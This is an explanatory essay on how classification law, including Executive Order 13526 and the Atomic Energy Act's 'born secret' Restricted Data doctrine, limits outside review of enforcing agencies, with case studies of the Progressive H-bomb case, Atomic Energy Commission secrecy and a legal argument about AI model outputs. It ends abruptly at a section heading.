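# Secrecy and the outside review of agencies that enforce prohibitions

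## Classification and outside review

Classified information is restricted by law or executive order to people who hold a security clearance and need it for official work. Agencies that enforce prohibitions, for instance on trade in nuclear material, tend to hold a lot of it, including reports on who may be breaking the ban and details of how inspectors would find out. People outside these agencies' control, such as legislators, auditors, courts, scholars and the press, also review their work. Much of this outside review covers only whether an agency follows its rules. In a renewal review, outsiders consider whether the agency or its powers should continue, which is difficult when the agency itself has classified the evidence on its results and on the danger it is meant to prevent.

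The US Congress came close to this situation in 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the power lapses unless Congress renews it. The program is reputed to be vital for preventing terrorist attacks and catching foreign spies, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), yet attempts to extend it temporarily failed that June. By late September, an opinion of the court that supervises such surveillance was almost two weeks past its statutory deadline for declassification. Baratta (2026) wrote in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the director of national intelligence appeared to be withholding the opinion, which Baratta thought could strengthen the case for reform.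 Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats were pressing in November for renewal before the newly elected Congress took over.

Several agencies use Section 702, and a court at least examines how they use it. Outside review would be harder with a single agency that administers a ban, estimates the danger the ban is meant to prevent, counts its own successes, and classifies both the estimate and the count. A legislature deciding whether to renew that agency could rely on what the agency chose to release, or it could send in outside reviewers with security clearances, who may see classified information but may not publish it.

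### How information becomes secret

Most American secrecy rests on a presidential order. Barack Obama signed the current one, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and it still governed in August 2026. An official may classify information under it only when four conditions hold:

- The official has original classification authority, which is written permission to decide that something is secret in the first place.
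- The government owns, produces or controls the information.
- The information belongs to one of eight listed categories. Among them are intelligence sources and methods (the people and techniques that yield secret information), information from foreign governments, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction.
- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

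The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt is supposed to choose the lower level or not classify the information at all.

To read classified records, a person needs a clearance (a favorable decision on eligibility by an agency head or a delegate), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. The order defines need to know as a finding by the executive branch that the person requires the information for a lawful governmental function. Journalists and independent scholars have no such function. Agencies may waive the requirement for historical researchers and for former senior presidential appointees who want to reread papers they handled in office. The former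 head of an enforcing agency may therefore be able to consult the file on a disputed decision when the agency's critics cannot. Originator control can narrow access further, because an agency that supplies information may mark it to forbid anyone from passing it on without that agency's consent.

Few people make original classification decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, lists 1,661 officials with that authority across 19 agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Far more people practice derivative classification, which means marking a new document as secret because it repeats or draws on secret material. Cleared staff can generally do this without any special authority. They follow the markings on their sources or a classification guide, in which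 an agency lists what to protect and at what level. When a report draws on several secret sources, its author must carry over the longest period of secrecy among them. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that the separate items do not. A table of inspection results could be classified under that rule even if each result was unclassified on its own.

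The official who classifies something must set a date or event for its release. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25. Records of permanent historical value become public automatically at the end of their 25th year, unless the agency head invokes one of nine exemptions. The exemptions cover, for example, intelligence methods still in use and information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Some exempt material can stay secret for 50 or 75 years. A legislature that voted on an agency every five years would vote about five times before the records behind its first decision were due for automatic release.

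Earlier release is mainly up to the official who classified the information, that official's successor or a supervisor. Closing the agency changes little, since an agency that takes over its functions and records counts as the originator.

The order does not change the Atomic Energy Act, under which a category of nuclear information called Restricted Data is secret from its creation, whoever creates it. Information classified under the order, called national security information, becomes secret only when an official decides that it should. A president can replace an executive order without Congress, as Obama did when he revoked the 1995 order and its amendments, but changing a statute requires legislation.

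### Prohibited reasons for classifying

Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. They also may not do so to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency, to restrain competition, or to hold back information that needs no protection. This is probably the most important passage in the order for outside review, because reviewers look for lawbreaking, waste and error.

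Its weakness is the phrase "in order to", which makes the prohibition depend on motive. Suppose a report describes a secret inspection technique and shows that it rarely works. An official who classifies the report can truthfully say that disclosure would expose the technique. It is very hard to prove from the document that the official also wanted to hide the failure.

Enforcement begins inside the agency that classified the information. A senior official runs self-inspections, and supervisors must withdraw classification authority from anyone who recklessly disregards the standards or repeatedly misapplies them. Penalties range from a reprimand to removal. Employees who hold the information may challenge its classification status if they think it is improper, and agencies must protect them from retribution.

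The next layer is ISOO, whose director can inspect agencies and require them to declassify information that they keep secret in violation of the order. The agency may appeal to the President, and the information stays secret until the President decides. Employees who lose a challenge can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members represent the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The panel's declassification rulings bind the whole government and only the President can overturn them, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). All these enforcers belong to the executive branch.

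These outside checks have a modest reach. ISOO reports that in fiscal year 2024 its staff inspected five agencies and checked nine classification guides, eight of which were deficient in some respect. They also read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent, most often a missing list of sources. Such errors are mostly clerical and are weak evidence for or against anyone hiding a failure. One agency's course for derivative classifiers lacked some of the required material on prohibited reasons for classification, a finding that bears more directly on Section 1.7. Only one employee's challenge, from the National Security Agency, reached the appeals panel that year, and the panel upheld the classification. Cleared staff may seldom encounter improper secrecy, or they may seldom think it worth contesting, and the number of appeals is not enough to tell which.

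Members of the public can also ask an agency to review a specific document for declassification, and can appeal a refusal to the same panel. The panel decided 14 such appeals in fiscal year 2024 and closed another 44 without a ruling, with roughly 1,200 pending. In the decided cases it released 20 of 33 documents in full and six in part. Those are good odds for an appellant who gets a decision, but one of the cases concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, more than 60 years earlier. ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than half of the backlog exists because agencies missed their own time limits. At that pace, the procedure is more useful to historians than to a legislature that will vote soon.

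Courts have less scope to review classification. The order creates no right that a private person can enforce against the government. However, the Freedom of Information Act, as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, lets agencies withhold national security records only if they are "in fact properly classified" under an executive order. A judge hearing a records request can therefore ask, at least in principle, whether an agency classified the records for a legitimate reason.

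### Outside reviewers and their questions

Reviewers ask about legality (does the agency obey the law?), performance (does it work well?) and need (should it exist?). Each question calls for different evidence, and most kinds of reviewer specialize.

| Reviewer | Usual question | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Legality | The legal authority for an action and the facts of the particular case |
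| Auditors | Performance | Spending, targets, inspection records and the method behind reported results |
| Legislators | All three, and need above all when a term expires | The estimate of the danger, its basis, the agency's effect on it, and the alternatives |
| Scholars | Performance and need | Data and methods in enough detail to repeat or dispute the analysis |
| Press | Legality and performance | Documents, and people who are free to talk about them |

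A clearance helps with the third column, but a reviewer who holds one is not free to show the public all the evidence behind the conclusions. For example, the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, wrote a summary of the intelligence that presidents received on al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) records that this summary and 17 of the Commission's interview transcripts remain classified against the Commission's stated wishes. The Board, an advisory body that Congress created, has urged their release but can only make recommendations.

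The history of one office in the Department of Homeland Security shows how different judging an agency's performance can be from judging the need for it. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was due to close on December 21, 2023 unless Congress acted, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023). The office survived that date, and in March 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, testified about its performance. In GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), auditors reported progress on problems they had identified earlier and asked for further improvements. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office from 2023 to 2025, later defended the need for it in an opinion piece, arguing that dismantling it would make a successful attack more likely and save little money. Congress nevertheless broke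 the office up in its 2026 spending bill and spread its staff, money and functions around the department, according to the blog post *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026).

GAO's audit could not have settled Callahan's claim, which depends on how likely such an attack is and how much the office reduced that likelihood. Officials are allowed to classify intelligence on both points. Congress kept the office's functions, so the break-up does not amount to a finding that the danger had passed.

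In a hypothetical case, a veterinary inspectorate enforces a ban on importing cattle from a region where a contagious disease is common. It stays within its statute, treats importers fairly and intercepts nearly every smuggled herd at low cost. Then the disease dies out in the region. Judges and auditors would still find nothing wrong with how the inspectorate works, but it would have nothing left to prevent. Outsiders would notice, because veterinarians publish disease counts. If the inspectorate had classified the counts, its record of interceptions would look as good as ever, and a legislature relying on public evidence would have little reason to stop renewing the inspectorate.

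### Why an AI ban would produce secrets

An AI ban would be a legal prohibition on developing AI beyond a set limit, enforced through inspections and penalties. No such ban exists, although an international agreement for one has been drafted, so any account of its enforcers' secrecy has to be inferred from present law. The enforcers would have several reasons for secrecy. A developer who knew how inspectors search for undeclared computing facilities could hide from them. Foreign governments would pass on tips in confidence, and the current classification order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of such information causes damage. Research on how to exceed the limit could help someone exceed it. The agency's threat assessment, its official estimate of how likely and how harmful the danger is, would probably draw on all of this material, and its authors would then have to copy the secrecy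 markings into it.

The order does bar officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, though an agency enforcing an AI ban would presumably argue that much AI research has one. When only a small part of a document is secret, officials should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable, so an agency might be able to publish a threat assessment's conclusions while withholding its sources. A new agency would also need to be granted original classification authority. Until then, it would have to send anything it thought should be classified to an agency with that authority, which would have 30 days to decide.

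## The Restricted Data provisions of the Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear information is the main exception to classification by executive order, because Congress made it secret by statute. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, passed less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, created the category of Restricted Data and gave control of it to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress replaced the law in 1954, and that version is still in force. The Department of Energy now runs the classification program.

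### The two definitions

The 1954 definition, which appears in *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter of a handbook on security classification, follows the 1946 one closely.

| Part of the definition | 1946 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "all data concerning" | "all data concerning" |
| Weapons | "the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
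| Material | "the production of fissionable material" | "the production of special nuclear material" |
| Energy | "the use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |
| Exclusion | Data that the Commission determines may be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | Data "declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category" under a separate section |

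The phrase "all data" has no qualifier. Unlike the executive order, the definition does not require that the government control the information or that its disclosure be expected to cause damage, and it treats a law of physics the same way as an engineering drawing.

The first of the three subjects is weapons, to which the 1954 text adds "design". The second is the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The third includes reactors that generate electricity, so Restricted Data extends well beyond weapons to a civilian industry.

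Data can leave the Restricted Data category only through the exclusion. In 1946 Congress put the test for release inside the definition, and any adverse effect on defense was enough to keep data secret. The 1954 Act moved the test to its own section and changed it to whether officials can publish the data "without undue risk", so they may accept some risk for the sake of a benefit. According to the handbook chapter, Congress wanted to make civilian uses easier and to share some information with other countries.

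Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the law, from December 1945, was narrower. It would have left basic science free and let the Commission restrict only related technical information. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House Committee on Government Operations study of federal control over privately generated research, describes how McMahon's committee dropped this distinction. News of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada had broken while the committee was working on the bill. The committee also changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

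### Secret from creation

Under the Act, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret without any official's decision, which reverses the usual default. Quist observes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the government can remove information from this category but has no power to add any. Department of Energy staff review documents and assign them one of the three classification levels, such as Secret, but on this doctrine the information was already covered before they saw it.

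Lawyers and officials call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Neither phrase is in the Act, which does not state that Restricted Data is classified. As Quist points out, readers have to infer this from the provisions on declassifying it.

The doctrine grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, whose existence was itself secret. In January 1947 the Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of the project's documents, each secret until someone reviewed it. It took more than a year to release a substantial amount. In August 1948 the Commission opened most research in physics and biology, but it excluded the fission process and the properties of elements above atomic number 90. These exclusions effectively ruled out unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

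Restricted Data also has no expiry date. A clause in the House bill for the 1954 Act would have kept data classified for only three years unless officials specifically found, in the last six months of that period, that defense required up to three more. The clause would have made the agency review its own secrets before renewing their classification, but Congress dropped it. In 1979 the Department of Energy reviewed 25 Manhattan Project patent applications that had sat in sealed packages for most of the time since the 1940s, and concluded that all 25 still contained Restricted Data.

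The automatic release of old records under the executive order does not solve this. Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Energy and the Archivist of the United States to plan how to prevent the accidental release of Restricted Data during that process.

### Declassification and Formerly Restricted Data

The text of the Act still refers to "the Commission", but the Secretary of Energy now holds the power to declassify. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must review Restricted Data continuously and release whatever meets the "undue risk" test. If the data relate primarily to the military use of atomic weapons, the Department of Defense must agree, and the President settles any dispute. In 1980 the Department of Energy told the House committee that only officials of assistant secretary rank or higher could make an original decision to declassify. More junior staff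 applied those decisions to individual documents.

The two departments can also jointly remove from the category data that relate primarily to the military use of weapons, if they judge that the ordinary system for defense information will protect the data well enough. Officials call this information Formerly Restricted Data, a misleading name because it is still classified. The ordinary system's rules make it easier for the armed forces to handle, but the government may share it with other countries only under a formal agreement for cooperation. The departments can return weapon design information to the original category if the reasons for removing it no longer apply.

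A similar procedure covers information about other countries' atomic programs, with the Director of National Intelligence in place of the Department of Defense. An outsider who disputes continued secrecy may therefore have to persuade two agencies that both use the information in their own work.

Full declassification appears to be permanent. Eric Fygi, the Department of Energy's deputy general counsel, wrote to the House committee in 1980 that he doubted the department could reclassify Restricted Data it had properly released. The Act did not address the matter, and a single decision could change the status of thousands of documents.

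### Penalties and injunctions

The main offense involving Restricted Data is communicating, transmitting or disclosing it with a guilty state of mind, and the penalty depends on what the person's state of mind was. Possessing the data is not in itself a crime.

- A person who intends to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation can receive life imprisonment and a fine of up to $100,000, according to the U.S. Code. The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for intent to injure the United States, if a jury recommended it.
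- A person who merely has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in either way faces up to ten years and $50,000 under the section on *Communication of Restricted Data*.
- Officials, contractors and licensees, present or former, can be fined up to $12,500 for knowingly giving Restricted Data to someone who lacks authorization. The U.S. Code requires no intent to cause harm here, and the same penalty covers anyone who conspires to receive the data.

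The last offense matters most to outside review. An employee who tells a reporter about a failed safeguard could be fined if the account includes Restricted Data and the employee knows or should know that it does, even if the employee and the reporter both want to improve security.

If the government judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General may also ask a court for an injunction to prevent the disclosure. The Espionage Act, which covers defense information generally, has no such provision.

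### A physicist working alone

On the Commission's reading, if a physicist with no government money and no access to secret papers works out at home how to make a smaller bomb, her calculation is Restricted Data as soon as she has made it. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, found in a study of the doctrine for the House committee that the Commission had held this view throughout its existence. The information could arise "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home" and still be secret.

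A private citizen may keep notes that contain Restricted Data. Department witnesses told the committee that the Act does not prohibit possession, and the committee concluded that the government cannot make private citizens submit such material for clearance. But anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent or send the department a full description within six months. The department can inspect the patent application and may request a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. In 1980 it was sponsoring 76 such orders on privately owned applications.

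Government lawyers were less certain than the Commission that Congress meant to cover private work. In 1947 the Attorney General saw "considerable indication" that it did, but suggested that Congress remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did not make the change. The hearings of 1946 offer some support for his reading. Secretary of War Robert Patterson complained there that the Espionage Act did not stop private persons from communicating military information they had discovered themselves. Patterson's complaint shows that at least some senators had heard of the gap, but not that they voted to close it.

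The issue became practical in 1960, when American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that might fit into small, easily hidden plants. The Commission amended its rules so that companies needed a permit for classified centrifuge work even if they wanted none of the government's data. Its staff later drafted a broader regulation, Part 26, to control all privately generated Restricted Data. A Justice Department lawyer replied in 1965 that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to private data or authorized the regulation. The department later accepted a version that did not specifically mention criminal penalties.

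When the Commission published the proposal, the atomic energy committee of the New York City Bar Association objected that Congress had never clearly considered private data, since important private research began only after 1954. The Commission revised the draft again, then shelved it in 1969. From then on it relied on contracts that involved no payment, in which researchers agreed to follow its secrecy rules. Its reliance on these agreements suggests that it doubted its legal power over private research.

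### The *Progressive* case

Courts had little occasion to consider these provisions until *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, tried to explain the hydrogen bomb. In 1978 the magazine asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on government secrecy. Morland was a former air force pilot who had taken a few science courses at college. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how he spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and visiting weapons plants and museums. His article set out how he thought a hydrogen bomb worked.

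DeVolpi and his three co-authors, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, reviewed a draft for the magazine. None of them had worked on weapons or seen secret material about fusion bombs. They found serious technical errors and some plausible ideas that were new to them. The draft gave no sizes, proportions or precise shapes, and a country that started from it would still need a development program costing billions of dollars. Most of the four thought publication harmless, but George Stanford worried that it would remove some of the bomb's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Sam Day, the managing editor, answered that mystique did not deter governments capable of building the bomb. He thought it mainly kept the American public out of the debate.

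Another reviewer, a graduate student, passed the draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to publish it and then sent it to the Energy Department. The editors submitted their final version themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data but that cuts and rewriting would make it publishable. The magazine refused to change it. On March 9, 1979, federal district judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the defendants from disclosing any Restricted Data in the article (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). He issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

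The government did not accuse Morland of using stolen or leaked documents. It argued that an article could be Restricted Data even if it was the author's own work and drew partly on public sources, because the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time. The government also had to address the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice White had noted in that case that Congress had not expressly authorized an injunction. The government said that the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorized one in this case.

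The magazine replied that the Act forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data and does not mention publishing. Goodale (1979) made the same point in *'Born Classified'*, shortly before the injunction. He was an executive of the New York Times Company, which had won the earlier case. He noted that the Espionage Act uses "publish" in some sections and "communicate" in others. He also attacked the argument about combining public facts, on the grounds that every invention combines them. But he doubted that the magazine should press for a final ruling, because the courts seemed unsympathetic.

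Judge Warren sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably no "do-it-yourself" guide and wrote that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and develop the bomb faster. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He read "communicates" to include publishing in a magazine, and he held that the statute was neither vague nor overbroad. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), he also said he had hoped to avoid a situation that might set "a dangerous precedent".

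The magazine appealed, and the Supreme Court declined in July to order a faster hearing. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, sent a letter containing substantially the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley on September 15. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, which was not among the known recipients, printed the letter. The government dropped both cases on September 17 because there was no longer a secret to protect. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the appeal on October 1. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

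A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the secret court papers. The government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the defendants bore legal costs of about $250,000. The judge refused to withdraw his orders.

No higher court decided whether "communicate" includes "publish", whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret, or how widely known a fact must be before it stops being Restricted Data. Judge Warren did not expressly rule on the born-secret doctrine either, although his decision is hard to explain without it. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, considers the opinion still a precedent. The House committee called its value as precedent unclear, which seems more accurate because the ruling was preliminary and no appeal court reviewed it.

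### The House committee's inquiry

The House committee spent nine months in 1980 investigating how far the Act extends to private ideas, and held three days of hearings. Energy Department witnesses declined to discuss the case while the Justice Department considered prosecutions, and the Justice Department declined to brief the subcommittee during settlement talks. The newly released court papers had not arrived by the committee's deadline, so its report gave a factual account and held back findings and recommendations on Restricted Data.

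The material it did collect was awkward for the department. The department's weapons experts were supposed neither to confirm nor to deny published accounts of bomb design. Yet the government had filed a public affidavit in which the Secretary of Defense affirmed that Morland's account of the basic principles was, in general, correct. The affidavit gave anyone unsure about the article good reason to believe it.

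Four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn in April 1979 to ask for an investigation of such disclosures. The department classified their letter and did not declassify it until March 19, 1980, the day before the subcommittee's hearing on the case. By then publications with national circulation had printed it in full. When a reporter asked why it was still classified, an assistant secretary answered that the department was "no longer taking action to control" it. The letter may well have contained sensitive details, but classifying it restricted a complaint to Congress about how officials had used their power to classify.

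The department maintained that the Act had worked because two courts had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the information was public anyway. He asked Fygi whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself, and Fygi conceded that this "may very well be true". The evidence makes this plausible, since the committee had found that the department rarely tested its imposing statute and had some reason to avoid testing its limits.

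### An AI model's output

If a chatbot gives a user correct instructions for part of a nuclear weapon, the answer fits the words "all data concerning" weapon design in the definition of Restricted Data, although no human wrote it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, rely on the *Progressive* case to argue that the developer might then be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the answer from public sources.

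According to Zhang and Henderson, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run it without the filters. They suggest that if nuclear secrets can be retrieved from the weights, the weights themselves may have been born secret during training.

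Determining who would have committed a crime is harder. A model has no legal intent, so a prosecutor would have to show that the developer had reason to believe the information would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think a company's own public warnings about nuclear risks could help prove this. If so, the law would penalize companies for being candid about those risks, and outsiders would learn less about what models can do.

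Zhang and Henderson's view that liability is highly likely goes further than the precedent allows. Judge Warren granted an injunction against a magazine whose editors knew exactly what they were about to print. A developer may have no idea that a particular answer is in its model, and cannot easily find out, because only someone with access to the real designs can tell whether an answer is accurate, and that person is not free to say. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure that small developers can use. They also warn that the Act might override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, and they wonder whether controls on information are still the right tool if models can reconstruct the secrets.

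### The case for the provisions and the case against

The best argument for secrecy from birth is that a private researcher could publish a new weapon design before any official had heard of it, and no later order could recall it. The government told Judge Warren that Congress had wanted a chance to assess such information before it spread. In a 1980 letter to the House committee, the Energy Department added that terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons made the doctrine as necessary as it had been after the Second World War.

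Wartime evidence suggests that withholding a private discovery can matter. In 1940, before the government showed any interest in controlling such work, American physicists held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made faulty measurements, concluded that it would not, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks their program might have gone quite differently if they had read the American results.

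Withholding research from publication can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that leading fission researchers no longer appeared in American and British journals. He deduced that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to build a bomb. The graphite paper stayed private because its authors agreed to withhold it, but a statute is less effective against someone determined to publish, as Hansen's letter showed.

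The Act covers everything in three fields except what officials have released, and the main objection is that outsiders cannot know what has been released. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew this with certainty, and that scientists therefore dared publish only what they knew to be stale. *The Progressive* made the same objection as a constitutional argument about fair notice. The Commission's partial answer was that information in areas it had already opened was not born secret. That helps researchers who stay well inside an open area but does little for those whose work is new.

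The requirement of intent or "reason to believe" offers some protection, since a teacher who unknowingly repeats a secret in a lecture would be hard to convict. But a court can issue an injunction long before a trial, and Judge Warren seems to have inferred the magazine's state of mind largely from the danger he saw in the article.

### Consequences for outside review

Restricted Data is in some ways harder to review than ordinary classified information. Under the executive order, a reviewer can ask who classified a document, under which category, and what damage that official expected. If information is secret from the moment it is created, there may be no such decision to examine. The order's ban on classifying information to hide mistakes is of little use against this initial secrecy, because there is no official whose motive could be investigated.

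Reviewers also lose their safest alternative, doing the work themselves. Where only the executive order applies, an independent scholar can usually study the same problem from public sources and publish the result. Under the Act, the scholar's own analysis may be Restricted Data and therefore secret. A physicist who calculated that a safeguard against bomb-making would fail might have to describe a workable bomb to prove it, and the agency responsible for the safeguard could ask a court to stop publication.

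In other respects a statute is easier to deal with, because the definition, the test for release and the penalties are all public and only Congress can change them. The Energy Department cannot add a fourth subject to the definition, although officials may be able to classify related information under the executive order. Congress also wrote into the Act that the government should encourage the spread of technical information, for the sake of criticism and "public understanding", and critics can hold the department to that purpose.

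In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York bar committee, proposed that Congress amend the Act so that atomic data would be "born free" except for weapons information and anything else the Commission could show to be dangerous. A panel reporting to Congress in 1956 also wanted to confine the doctrine to weapons. Officials have since declassified much reactor technology, but the Department of Energy still defines Restricted Data to include data on the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

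## How secrecy affected oversight of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb program in January 1947 and closed in January 1975. It is a useful case for studying how secrecy affects outside review because it enforced legal limits on who could hold nuclear material, owned many of the plants whose safety it judged, and controlled what outsiders could learn about them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required it to own all fissionable material and every plant that made bomb components. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, and from then on the Commission had to produce weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (1992) writes in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the agency that now regulates reactors, that the Commission gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion.

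### Conflicting roles

Safety rules cost money, and in the 1950s utilities were already wary of the expense and risk of nuclear power. The Commission therefore tried to write rules that would protect the public without driving investors away. A frank estimate of the damage from a reactor accident helped the Commission's regulatory staff but hurt its Division of Reactor Development, which was meant to encourage the industry.

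The conflict was sharper at the Commission's own sites. Congress had exempted weapons factories from licensing, and the Commission's policy let it depart from its reactor safety standards for "overriding national security considerations". The director of regulation could advise on government reactors but had no authority over them. Contractors ran most of these sites and employed about 125,000 people in 1969, while the Commission itself employed about 7,200. The same five commissioners remained in charge of the whole agency even after it gave its regulators a separate director in 1961 and a separate location in 1963.

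### The 1947 memorandum

The clearest evidence that the Commission used secrecy to protect itself comes from its first months. Manhattan Project doctors had injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a presidential panel that reported in 1995, traced what happened to their findings. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it revealed nothing that the declassification guide still protected. On February 28, 1947, a Commission declassification officer disagreed, writing that the report's "coldly scientific" manner would have a very poor effect on the public. The officer added that the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit" unless the doctors had obtained the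 necessary legal documents.

On April 17 Colonel O. G. Haywood made this reasoning a general instruction in a memorandum to the Commission's office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), the memorandum barred the release of any document that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Staff were to classify such documents as Secret.

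Declassification staff at first applied the rule even to routine checks on plant workers. In May another colonel explained that it covered only experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body. But ACHRE found in the Commission's files that public relations and insurance officials kept reviewing medical reports before release until at least April 1949. The insurance branch warned that one report "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees", but did not oppose publication.

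In 1947 Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, required that experiments offer some hope of helping the patient, and by November he also required the patient's informed consent in writing. The plutonium injections had met neither condition. The Commission used the same rules to decide which past experiments it could declassify, so the ones that broke them stayed secret. An outsider who judged the program by its released reports would have seen mainly the experiments that looked acceptable. A fuller report on the injections, finished in 1950, became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

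The officials may not have broken any secrecy rules. Under government guidelines of the time, classifiers were supposed to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security, and some officials may have thought that hostile public opinion endangered the country. President Truman restricted classification to national security in 1951. According to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information's *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996), President Nixon's 1972 order went further and named types of information that nobody could classify. Still, in the late 1940s the Commission told the public that only national security justified secrecy, while it applied other tests in private.

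Formal secrecy over human experiments then declined. ACHRE found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government classified the existence of such research, and in 1955 the Commission's medical advisers reported that less than 5 percent of its medical program was classified. Officials and researchers used less formal methods instead. Officials told participants in some discussions of military medical research to keep unclassified information from the press, and researchers used a cover story when they collected the bones of stillborn infants to study fallout.

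### Releases from the weapons plants

The Commission's motives for secrecy are harder to separate at the weapons plants. Data on a plant's radioactive emissions could help a foreign government estimate how much plutonium the plant made, so the Commission had a real security reason to withhold them. The same data could also alarm workers and nearby residents.

In 1989 a Senate committee chaired by John Glenn published a report on hazards at the weapons plants, mainly between 1947 and 1954. It drew on records of an October 1948 meeting where a Commission advisory committee discussed radiation releases from the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state. According to The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989), enough was known by then to raise concerns about workers' health, but the advisers decided not to recommend a temporary shutdown. Glenn said that the government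 had exposed large numbers of workers to potentially dangerous risks and "did nothing to warn them". More than 600,000 people had worked at the plants by 1989.

In 1949 operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive material into the air in a secret exercise called the Green Run. In late 1993 the General Accounting Office listed 13 intentional releases by the government, and the Defense and Energy Departments found far more when they searched their own files. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) concluded that officials had concealed information about releases partly for national security and partly for other reasons. Environmental laws now generally require public notice and comment before a release, but secrecy can weaken those procedures, and ACHRE was not sure that current law would prevent another Green Run.

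This is weaker evidence of self-protection than Haywood's memorandum, because a sincere concern for security could explain much of the silence. The reason for the silence made little difference to people living near Hanford, who could not take precautions against releases they had not heard about.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

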